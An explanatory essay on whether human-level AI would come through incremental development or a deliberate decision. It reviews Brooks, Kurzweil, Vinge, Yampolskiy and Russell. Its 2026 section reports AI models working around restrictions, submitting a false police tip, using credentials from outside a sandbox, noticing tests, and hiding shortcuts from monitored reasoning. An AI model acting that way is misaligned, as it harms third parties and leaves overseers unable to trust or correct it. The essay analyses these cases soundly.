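# Whether human-level AI would arrive through incremental development or a deliberate decision to build it

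## What the question asks

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do, from drafting a contract to planning an experiment. It need not think or feel as people do. Writers have long disagreed about how it would arrive. Some expect an incremental route, in which it grows out of a long series of improvements, each useful in its own right, with no single step that creates it. Others think it would come only by a deliberate route, in which a person, company or state makes it a goal and organises work to reach it. The disagreement matters in practice because a society that wants to slow, steer or refuse a technology needs to know whether anyone ever decides to build it.

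### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for human-level AI as a research goal. "General" refers to breadth across tasks, whereas narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, however well. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the difference with AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both outdo people, but each in a single domain. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. In his early definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) left open how it would be built. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Genewein and colleagues require more, namely a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem.

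There is no agreed threshold for human-level AI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the standard. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and measure them by adapting psychological tests designed for people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Genewein and colleagues set a lower standard, which is the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks.

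*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the comparison with humans. It argues that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "the level of a human" picks out no reference point, and that people are competent only at the kinds of task their surroundings have prepared them for. This seems right as an objection to a mathematical definition. It is a weaker objection to asking how human-level AI would arrive, since one can ask how a town became a city without naming the population at which it did so. But the vagueness means that informed people can disagree about whether human-level AI has already arrived. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (February 2026) says that most experts consider ChatGPT narrow AI. In September, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had greeted the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra by saying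 that AGI was here.

ChatGPT and GPT-6 Astra are large language models. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values. Engineers set those values by training the network to predict text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, reason through problems and operate software. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or use a model.

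By late 2026 such models do a good deal of skilled work on their own. In mathematics, AI has proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It has also proposed a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. Genewein and colleagues list both results, along with the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft repairs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that operates a computer through its screen to fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data and test software. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Latent Space reports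 that it scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built on unfamiliar puzzles. In their November revision, Genewein and colleagues call current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

### A goal set, dropped and taken up again

AI research began with the general goal of simulating intelligence in machines. In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people study this for two months the following summer at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire. Their proposal, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence "so precisely" that a machine could simulate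 it. They wanted machines that use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they mentioned no product or customer. Their seven topics included networks of artificial neurons and the role of randomness in creative thought. They thought the main obstacle was that people could not write good enough programs, and that the slowness of the machines was secondary.

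Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, write that McCarthy expected to succeed within a few months. The proposal's goal was a little more modest, a significant advance on one or more of the problems. The problems proved much harder than expected, and over the following decades most of the field turned to solving one kind of problem at a time. Voss and Jovanović point out that much of the intelligence then stayed with the programmer, who worked out how to do a task such as playing chess and wrote the method down. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, is the best-known product of that approach.

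Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who began working on general intelligence at 16, said in an interview (Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*) that he took his doctorate in mathematics because computer science departments in the 1980s wanted narrow AI. He added that until about 2002, building a community around what he privately called "real AI" had looked hopeless. That year he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI and needed a title, but "real AI" would have insulted everyone else in the field. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind with general intelligence as its aim, suggested "artificial general intelligence".

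Accounts of who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" differ slightly. Voss and Jovanović credit Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss jointly, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, credits Legg and claims only to have spread the term. He also acknowledges that Mark Gubrud (1997) had earlier written of "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Goertzel objected to the rival term "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred, because it implied that existing systems were "weak", which was rude to their builders, and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

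In 2006, shortly after the revival, Goertzel and a colleague held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. He discovered there that many researchers already had AGI projects but kept quiet about them because they feared for their reputations. A field's published aims are therefore weak evidence of what its members are trying to do. Researchers may present general ambitions as narrow work, or, once AGI attracts money, present narrow work as AGI.

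### Pace, aim and design

People who argue over whether human-level AI will "just happen" are usually arguing about more than one thing, including pace. Arrival is gradual if many intermediate systems come into use along the way, each a modest advance on the last, and sudden if a single step covers most of the distance. Gradual arrival can still be fast, since a hundred small steps can fit into two years. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the gradual side in *The Singularity* (2008), IEEE Spectrum's special report on machine superintelligence, predicting a period of arrival rather than a single event. The answer can also change partway. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) expects that without effective regulation, a messy run of improvements will blur the line between narrow AI and AGI, and he notes that many experts expect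 a self-accelerating process once machines have crossed it.

Whether anyone adopts human-level AI as a goal and organises work to reach it is a separate question from how gradually it arrives. Brooks, for example, forecasts gradual development and also holds that no one builds a mind by accident. Kurzweil too expects many small steps, so he and Brooks are closer on pace than their reputations suggest.

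Design concerns what kind of AI arrives. A human-like mind resembles ours in its workings, feelings or sense of self, whatever its ability, and human-level AI may or may not have one. Gubrud made this distinction in 1997. The systems he had in mind could be modelled on the human brain but did not have to be, and they needed no consciousness or any other quality irrelevant to the job, so long as they could replace people in running a factory or planning a battle. Voss and Jovanović make design part of their test for aim. They count research as directly aimed at AGI only if it is a step in a detailed plan for building it, and they want that plan to follow the requirements of human-like cognition. Work on language models fails that test, whatever goal the laboratory doing it has announced. They also thought it extremely unlikely that language models would grow into AGI with minor enhancements,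 a judgement that looks much weaker after three years of progress. Even if they had been right, they would have shown only that the laboratories had chosen a poor method, and the laboratories could still have been aiming at AGI.

Each question has two answers, which gives eight combinations, and any of the eight could happen. Some of the examples below adapt cases from Yampolskiy (2015), *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, which collected them for another purpose. The example of a network that wakes up comes from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who wrote in the same IEEE Spectrum report as Brooks. The final row is hypothetical.

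| Pace | Aim | Copies the human mind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Intended | No | A company sets out to build AGI and improves its language models release by release |
| Gradual | Intended | Yes | A robotics laboratory gives a machine a child's abilities one after another: sight, speech, dexterity, social sense |
| Gradual | Unintended | No | Bess's run of improvements blurs narrow AI into AGI |
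| Gradual | Unintended | Yes | Firms add emotional responses to their products to please users, until one product has something like a human character and a human range of skills |
| Sudden | Intended | No | Researchers start a "seed" program that rewrites itself and passes human level in one run |
| Sudden | Intended | Yes | Engineers scan a volunteer's brain and the first complete emulation works |
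| Sudden | Unintended | No | A worldwide network of embedded chips becomes intelligent, in a way quite unlike a person |
| Sudden | Unintended | Yes | A brain simulation for medical research turns out to reason as its donor did |

The questions are logically independent, meaning that the answer to one does not determine the answer to another, but the answers may still be correlated in practice. Copying a brain takes scanners, money and years, so it is hard to find an example in which someone copies a mind unintentionally. The last row is an example only because the medical researchers intended to build a simulation but not a general intelligence. Whether they "meant to do it" depends on which of the two "it" refers to. The word "decision" is ambiguous in the same way.

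### Three senses of "decision"

The deliberate route to human-level AI requires an explicit choice to build it. People make that choice when they consider whether to build human-level AI, described as such, are free to refuse, and start the work by deciding to go ahead. The choice need not be public, and several companies may each make it separately.

In its pure form, the incremental route consists entirely of small choices that many people make for their own reasons. Together these choices produce human-level AI, though nobody chose that outcome. Calling the result an accident is misleading, because every choice may be careful, expensive and fully deliberate.

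Someone can also choose Y expecting it to lead to X, but without seeking X. This differs from explicitly choosing X, and the difference shows if Y succeeds but X doesn't follow. A person who sought X has failed and will try something else, whereas a person who only foresaw it has lost nothing and may be relieved. Moral philosophers draw a similar line between what we intend and what we knowingly bring about. For example, a firm might sell programming assistants and expect them to hasten human-level AI, but be just as content with the sales alone. That firm has foreseen human-level AI but hasn't chosen it. A foreseen result can follow from one large choice or from each of a series of smaller ones, so two people can agree on every fact about a technology's history and still disagree about whether anyone decided on it.

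Penicillin is the standard example of an accidental discovery. In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, came back from holiday to find that a stray mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. He did not turn the mould's product into a usable medicine. A decade later, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, at Oxford, took up the work, purified the substance and tested it on infected mice. Governments and drug companies then paid for mass production during the Second World War. The discovery involved no decision in any of the three senses, but developing the drug took several explicit ones. For AI, the parallel would be an unexpected ability in a trained model, which someone must then choose to develop, sell or suppress.

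The atomic bomb fits the first sense better than almost anything else. The chemists who split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in 1938 were not looking for a weapon. But once physicists understood what fission made possible, the American government explicitly considered building a bomb, and by 1942 it had committed itself to an enormous programme. Gubrud adds the condition that a compelling threat drove the project in its early stages. Without such a threat, he argued, scepticism would prevail and a new technology would have to justify itself through immediate benefits. He was writing about molecular manufacturing, but the reasoning applies to any costly technology. It suggests that an explicit choice is more likely when there is a compelling threat, and a chain of small choices is more likely when there isn't.

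Nuclear weapons began as a clear case of explicit choice, but the arms race that followed within a few years was a clear case of a result that people foresaw and nobody sought. Gubrud observes that people saw the danger well in advance and still could not slow the race before thousands of missiles stood minutes from their targets. Each government chose its own next weapon, but neither side wanted the standoff that both expected.

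The Internet is a less clear case. The ARPANET, its main ancestor, went into service in 1969 with money from the American defence department's research agency, largely so that scientists could share scarce computers. In the 1970s Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed common rules to let different networks exchange data. In 1989 Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web to help physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, keep track of their documents. Each was an explicit choice, but for a narrower purpose than the global medium that resulted, so the Internet is a fair example of a chain of small choices. Yet J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the defence agency's computing office in the early 1960s, had already written half-jokingly of an "intergalactic" computer network. His vision influenced colleagues and helped to direct funding, though nobody adopted it as a plan and carried it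 through. A chain of small choices can therefore include, near its start, someone who imagined the whole. It would become an explicit choice if the later work happened because someone had committed to the whole, which is difficult to show for the Internet.

### Yampolskiy's taxonomy

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made an earlier attempt to separate intended from unintended routes. He identified eight pathways by which an AI system could become dangerous, based on whether the danger enters before or after deployment and which of four causes produces it: someone's purpose, someone's mistake, the system's environment, or the system's modification of itself. People can deliberately make a system dangerous by building it as a weapon or by hacking a harmless one after deployment. Mistakes include a designer giving a system the wrong goals before release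 and a deployed system misinterpreting a command. Environmental causes include a cosmic ray that flips the one bit responsible for a machine's friendliness. Yampolskiy thought the self-aware robot that rebels, familiar from films, was probably the least likely path.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, took Yampolskiy's scheme as its starting framework for classifying causes because it was simple, comprehensive and much cited. The scheme leaves a large gap in explaining how human-level AI might arrive, though, because it classifies the origins of danger. A company could build AGI on purpose and make it dangerous by mistake, or a criminal could get hold of an AI that nobody planned and deliberately make it dangerous. "Intended" in Yampolskiy's columns refers to the harm, so it doesn't show whether anyone meant to build the system.

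His examples of a system that nobody designed are exotic. Software might arrive in a signal from another civilisation, or emerge as a side effect of running stretches of inactive DNA as if they were computer code. Otherwise he thinks people will most likely design advanced AI directly or evolve it. He includes no separate pathway for the drift that Bess describes, in which ordinary products slowly become general, or for a result that people foresee and accept without wanting it, which is neither deliberate nor a mistake. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), refers to avoiding either "spontaneous emergence" or "deliberate creation" of dangerous AI, and again leaves out the many cases in between.

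Yampolskiy mainly argues that AI made malevolent on purpose is the worst kind, since a hostile designer can build in every other fault as well. He wanted the law to treat making it as a crime. Someone would then have to define the criminal act, and he admits in his conclusion that it is hard to tell a "malevolent AI" from a weapon system that is only slightly more effective than the last one.

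## Brooks's argument that no one builds a mind by accident

Yampolskiy's pathways include mistakes and freak events, so they allow for a dangerous AI that nobody meant to build. Rodney Brooks has argued since at least 2002 that this won't happen. Much of his reasoning comes from the way he built robots.

### Robots built in layers

In the early 1980s most builders of mobile robots divided the control program into successive stages that read the sensors, turned the readings into a map, planned a route, carried out the plan, and drove the motors. The robot could not run until every stage existed in some form, and improving one stage could force changes in the stages next to it.

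In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided the robot's control program by behaviour. He set out eight levels of competence. A level 0 robot avoids contact with objects. At level 1 it also wanders around, at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable, and at level 3 it builds a map and plans routes. At level 7 it would reason about how objects behave and revise its plans accordingly.

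Brooks first built a complete control system for level 0, debugged it thoroughly and never altered it again. He then added a layer that could read signals inside the level 0 system and replace some of them with its own. The level 0 system kept running underneath, so if the new layer failed to produce a result in time, the robot still behaved sensibly, though less cleverly. The parts were simple. To steer around obstacles, for example, the program treated every point the sonar detected as repelling the robot with a force that fell with the square of the distance. It added these forces to a pull towards the robot's intended heading to get the direction of travel.

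In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, Brooks recalled that other mobile robots of the time computed for 15 minutes, moved a couple of feet and computed again. His robot ran on a tiny onboard processor. On the first day it wandered around without hitting anything and avoided the people who walked up to it. When he presented the work in France, two senior researchers in the audience asked each other why this young man was throwing away his career.

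A builder who works this way always has a working machine to watch. Someone has to add each new ability, and if it causes trouble, the builder can disconnect the top layer and go back to the earlier robot. Brooks's forecasts about AI seem to assume that everyone would build it like this.

### The argument from 2002 to 2017

Brooks made his case piecemeal, in interviews, talks and essays. Put together, it has five premises:

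1. A machine able to take over would be as complex as an airliner, so nobody will build one by accident or alone.
2. A very bad robot would come after a mildly bad one.
3. People would notice the mildly bad one.
4. Having noticed, they would change course.
5. Meanwhile, people will take the same technology into their own bodies, so there will be no separate "us" for machines to displace.

Brooks concludes that AI will not take over by surprise. He uses the airliner comparison to rule out accidents and lone inventors. The remaining possibility is that large organisations build such machines deliberately and gradually, and there he relies on people responding to early warnings. He also finds reassurance in the merger of people with machines, an argument that, if it holds at all, does not depend on the others.

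Brooks has used the airliner comparison against two ideas. In 2002, in Salon's *Flesh, robots and God*, an interviewer asked him about a fiendish genius who builds a Frankenstein robot, and he replied that this was like somebody building a Boeing 747 in his backyard. In his 2003 TED talk, *Robots will invade our lives*, he used the 747 against the idea that such a machine might be built by accident. He did so again at the Singularity Summit, a conference on machine superintelligence, as Corwin (2007) reported in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*.

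The comparison is a much stronger argument against the lone genius than against the accident. A lone inventor has the intention but lacks the thousands of engineers, and even in 2026 no individual trains a leading model alone. In the accident version, a company may have the engineers and the money and lack only the intention. The size of the job does not rule out the company producing a mind while trying to make something else.

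Brooks's account of early warnings grew more detailed over the years. He told Salon that over the next 20, 30 or 40 years people would build robots one after another, decide which features they liked, and put controls in the "uppity" ones. In the TED talk he said that a mildly bad robot would have to come before a super-bad one, and that people would not let things go that far. In an essay on seven common mistakes in predicting the future of AI, Brooks (2017) described a longer sequence. Arrogant and unpleasant machines would come first, then quite annoying ones, then really grumpy ones, then ones somewhat less intelligent and belligerent than the last kind, which would want to be rid of humanity. People would adjust both the machines and their surroundings along the way. He granted that there might be difficulties but thought they would not be sudden.

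He blamed the expectation of a sudden shock on Hollywood, which keeps the world as it is and adds one new thing. In *Blade Runner*, the detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a human. Brooks had made the same point in his 2007 Summit talk, "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", which goatchurch (2007) partly transcribed in *The Panasonic Professor*. He asked his audience to imagine what Parisians watching a hot air balloon in 1783 could have predicted about the age of flight. He said general AI would likewise arrive in a world already much changed, and stressed that he had said "when", not "if".

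The merger premise also goes back to 2002. Tens of thousands of people already had cochlear implants, which connect to the nervous system and let them hear. Brooks told his children that their own children would rebel by getting a wireless Internet implant. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, his essay for IEEE Spectrum's special report, Brooks (2008) argued that people need not fear their machines because they would put the technology behind those machines into their own heads and so stay a step ahead.

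This is the weakest of his premises. In the same IEEE Spectrum report, the science journalist John Horgan wrote that observing neurons precisely requires inserting electrodes through holes drilled in the skull, which risks infection and brain damage. Language models needed only text and computers, and they have improved much faster than implants. An implant also wouldn't necessarily keep a person ahead of machines, since someone with a calculator in his head could do sums faster but still couldn't match a data centre.

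In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks gave a new reason for his confidence, telling readers to relax because malevolent AI was most likely centuries away. It would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people, and he thought that with spectacular luck the next 30 years would bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard. His example was the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner made by iRobot, a company he had co-founded. It finds its way around rearranged furniture and circles a dirty patch until it is clean, but it does not distinguish people from other obstacles.

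Brooks's claim that dangerous machines are remote has aged much worse than his separate claim that people will correct them gradually. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a single page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first course. He added that a system able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Language models now do both easily. Milder machines could still come before worse ones, but this progress leaves less time for correction than the decades Brooks had imagined, in which people would try out one robot after another.

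Brooks has not become much more impressed. Each January he scores the dated predictions he made in 2018, and he means to continue until he is 95. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up pretty well and were, if anything, too optimistic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars, AI chatbots* (2026). He had predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and he wrote that we are "not at all there". He does not expect to see in his lifetime a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of human existence as a six-year-old understands it. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, also added new predictions on five subjects, including humanoid robots and large language models. By the middle of the year, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018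 Predictions*, had retired the old tables, partly because many things had gone in directions that nobody expected. He is keeping the yearly update.

Brooks's verdicts on dogs and six-year-olds are about human-like minds. He could be right that nobody is close to building a self-aware robot and still be wrong about human-level AI, which need not be self-aware. His argument that no one builds a mind by accident has the same ambiguity. It is very hard to imagine anyone copying a human mind by accident, but not so hard to imagine developers building a system that can do most human work while aiming for something a little less ambitious.

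### Could a network wake up?

The purest case of an accidental mind would be a network that became intelligent simply by growing. Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that science might reach greater-than-human intelligence by several means. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008 he listed five, and in two of them nobody builds a mind. In his Internet Scenario, humanity together with its networks, computers and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In his Digital Gaia Scenario, the same happens to the network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects. Vinge thought the Internet Scenario would be the easiest to dispute, since there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. He thought Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because the everyday world would become so strange.

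Brooks wrote in the same report that some kind of general AI might already exist on Google's servers without anyone being aware of it. At the 2007 Summit he had asked Peter Norvig, who led research at Google, whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network. Brooks recalled Norvig replying that they had seen nothing like that.

Farber (2007) gave a different account at the time in *Google co-evolving with the Web*. He reported that someone, whom he did not name, asked Norvig about surprising emergent behaviour, and that Norvig gave two examples. In the first, Google had copied and indexed the Web, assuming that its index simply reflected what was there. People who wanted higher rankings then studied Google's methods and changed their pages, Google responded, and the Web changed in ways the company had not expected. The second example was unexpected behaviour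 in how computers balanced traffic between network switches. Brooks may have been remembering a different exchange, or he may have asked about minds and discounted an answer about web pages.

Either way, the answer supports Brooks's claim that no one builds a mind by accident. The contest over rankings was large-scale behaviour that nobody had designed, involving both people and software, and it was about as close to Vinge's Internet Scenario as anything in 2007. It was still nothing like a mind. Connecting more machines gives signals more paths to travel, but it doesn't add a process that favours good reasoning over bad, as training does for a neural network. The Internet has grown enormously since 2007 without showing signs of general intelligence. The systems now closest to human level came from training runs that companies planned and paid for.

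A related rumour was that Google was building general AI in secret. Goertzel had heard it often enough to write *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007) after visiting the company and talking with Norvig and others. He doubted it, though he could see why people believed it, given Google's money, computers, many AI researchers and enthusiastic leaders. A secret project would be a deliberate choice, not an accident, but outsiders could not see it, which is a problem for the premise that people would notice.

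Norvig's forecast raises another difficulty for that premise. He did not expect AGI to appear overnight, but Farber reports that he thought people would recognise it only with some hindsight. Brooks said something similar in his talk. In goatchurch's summary, there might be no clear line between people and machines by the turning point, so perhaps nobody would notice it. This need not contradict Brooks's confidence about bad robots, since people could miss the day AI reached human level and still notice a machine that misbehaved. But then they would be relying on visible faults for a warning, and would get no warning if a machine became more capable without showing any faults.

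### What the airliner comparison leaves out

Brooks is right that a complicated machine takes organised work, but a language model differs from an airliner in how it gets its abilities. Engineers specify nearly all of an airliner's abilities in its design, and they don't later discover that it can do an unrelated task. The engineers of a language model choose its size, its data and a score to raise, and its abilities develop during training. They intend to build a language model, but they may not intend, or know about, a particular ability that it ends up with.

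Brooks's early work suggests the same thing. The first of nine design principles in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* was that complex and useful behaviour need not come from a very complex control system. It may reflect a complex environment, and an observer may see complexity that the designer did not build in. For example, a robot that steers by adding up repulsive forces seems to show good judgement in a crowded room, even though nobody programmed a rule about crowds.

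The astronomer Fred Hoyle used the same aircraft in the early 1980s, when he compared the chance origin of life to a tornado sweeping through a junkyard and assembling a 747. Biologists usually reply that natural selection, unlike a tornado, keeps small improvements and builds on them. It produced human minds this way without anyone intending them. Training an AI system also keeps changes that raise its score. The parallel is loose, because people choose the score and pay for the computers, but it is close enough to undermine the inference that something complex must have been designed in every respect.

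Training also doesn't build abilities in separate layers. Further training changes values throughout a network, so an engineer cannot debug one ability, freeze it and build the next on top of it. A developer can restore an older copy of the whole model but cannot cleanly remove one unwanted skill.

Even the claim that nobody could do it alone is incomplete, because software is so easy to copy. After thousands of people have built a model, one person who obtains it can alter it. Corwin remarked after the 2007 talks that software is extremely powerful in proportion to the physical resources it needs. Brooks himself noted in 2017 that companies such as Facebook could release new features almost hourly because deploying code costs next to nothing, whereas the American air force was still flying bombers built in the early 1960s. He expected slow change because hardware is slow to change, with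 people worrying about physical wiring for decades. That forecast is sound for robots, but the most capable AI of 2026 is mainly software, which its developers can change for all its users at once.

Anyone who builds general AI will probably have meant to build a very capable system. A much more plausible accident is that a company sets out to build a capable system and gets one that is more general, or more dangerous, than it had planned.

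### Danger without malice

The grumpy and belligerent machines in Brooks's sequence would be easy to recognise as warnings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, thought he was looking for the wrong signs. Rob Bensinger's *Brooks and Searle on AI Volition and Timelines* (2015), the institute's reply to Brooks's 2014 post, says that the institute had never been worried about malice. Its concern was that a system that is very good at reaching goals is dangerous if the goals are wrong, whether or not it has feelings or ill will.

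There was also a dispute about dates. In the post on Robohub, Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions made since 1950 about when human-level AI would arrive. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and forecasters in every period tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that nobody knows. That seems fair, but it applies equally to his own estimate of "centuries".

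In 2017 Brooks addressed the argument about goals. He quoted an unnamed author's example of a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips, and which starts turning all the matter it can reach into them. Brooks answered that no such program could ever exist, because one smart enough to invent ways of subverting human society would also understand the trouble it was causing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to this passage in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that even if the machine understands the trouble it would cause, nothing in its goal counts against causing it if people left that trouble out of the goal. Russell had stated the general problem in an online discussion in 2014. When a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables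 to extreme values. For example, a scheduling program might deal with parcels delivered, drivers' speed and drivers' hours of sleep, but have a score that counts only parcels. If faster driving and less sleep deliver even a few more parcels, the best schedule by that score has exhausted people driving as fast as their vans will go, and improving the program only makes it better at finding that schedule.

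Brooks also rejected the proposed remedy of proving mathematically that an AI's goals match those of people. He observed that large teams working for years could not prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers, and that people lived with horses for thousands of years without proving theorems about them. The software example is a good argument against relying on proof, but the comparison with horses is a poor argument for relying on experience, because horses did not become markedly more capable every few months.

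Language models partly support both Brooks and Russell. Brooks expected great ability and an understanding of people to arrive together, and to a large extent they have. A current model can explain why nobody wants to be turned into paper clips. But that understanding has not reliably stopped models from doing things their developers did not want, which is Russell's point.

If Russell and the institute are right, mild faults may still come before grave ones, but they would look like clumsy service or clever cheating rather than bad temper. Brooks gave an example, though he did not present it as one. After he bought an airline ticket to a city, the web pages he visited filled with advertisements for tickets to the same city. He blamed a badly designed evaluation function, meaning that the software was optimizing for the wrong score. Many people have noticed this fault, and it persists, presumably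 because it costs advertisers little.

### Noticing and correcting faults in 2026

By 2026 developers were finding many small faults. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

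This supports Brooks in that the failures were mild and the company changed course. It fits less well with his view that developers would notice problems. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that the company took about two months to detect the false tip and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". Two months would hardly matter in a 40-year progression from one robot to the next, but it is long enough for a developer to release another model.

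The best evidence that developers can correct a fault comes from Anthropic's tests of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). If that drop carries over to ordinary use, it is the sort of correction that Brooks predicted.

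It is uncertain whether the improvement carries over to real use, because Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test. Anthropic said that this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test scores will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere, and nobody yet knows how much of the improvement comes from this. The November result therefore supports the premise that people change course, but it also gives more reason to doubt that they would notice if the change had failed.

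Google's evidence is more awkward for Brooks, because an attempted correction made the fault harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which engineers accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

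Google did find out, and it cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes there. People noticed and changed course, as Brooks said they would, but only because they had a second check that could catch shortcuts the model had not mentioned. The owner of a household robot already has such a check, because they can see what the robot does in the kitchen.

Brooks did not always assume that correction would happen on its own. According to goatchurch's record of his 2007 talk, a questioner asked afterward about armed robots. Brooks answered that these still had a human in the loop, but he thought it was time to write rules on independent targeting into the Geneva Conventions. He credited international bans with keeping biological weapons rare. His answer supports agreeing on limits before the bad machine exists, though states or companies might fail to agree because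 they compete with each other.

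## Kurzweil's argument from many small steps

Brooks expected people to build intelligent machines one after another and correct each as they went. Ray Kurzweil expects a similar series of small steps, but he concludes that nobody will be able to refuse the outcome. Kurzweil is an American inventor who worked on speech recognition and reading machines for the blind. Since 1999 he has predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges who exchange typed messages with it will be unable to tell it from a person. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives his fullest argument for that date. He expects the Singularity itself around 2045, when machines will redesign themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow.

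### Cheap computing and useful programs

The argument starts from the price of calculation. Kurzweil estimated that a computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do the work of a whole human brain, though some estimates were a hundred times lower. Supercomputers in 2005 performed about 10¹⁴. He believed that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about once a year, which multiplies it by roughly a thousand in ten years and a million in twenty. He expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a human brain has by 2020.

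He calls the pattern behind this the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of a technology to design the next, so the gains compound. The law describes overall progress, and Kurzweil does not claim to know which company or product will succeed. He thinks information technology is predictable in the same way as a gas, whose overall behavior physicists can predict without knowing where any one molecule will go. If he is right, no single decision to build or to stop makes much difference. But a gas is predictable because it has a huge number of molecules, none of which matters much, while a few companies now pay for most of the leading AI systems.

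Next he points to the hundreds of narrow AI systems already at work in 2005. They routed emails and phone calls, read electrocardiograms about as accurately as doctors, landed aircraft and made investment decisions for funds worth more than a trillion dollars. Most had been research projects ten or fifteen years earlier. He compares people who asked what had become of AI to travellers in a rain forest asking where all the species were. He also quotes Brooks, who had complained of a "stupid myth" that AI had failed, even though it was already assigning airport gates and tuning car engines. Both men had noticed that people stop calling a technique AI once it works, which is another reason a gradual arrival could pass unnoticed.

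Each of these systems is useful enough to justify its cost, so somebody always has a reason to build the next one. Kurzweil quotes a 1997 remark by Bostrom that progress toward superintelligence has no natural stopping point, because every step is profitable. He concludes that strong AI, his term for AI at human level and beyond, is "emerging from many diverse efforts" and is inevitable.

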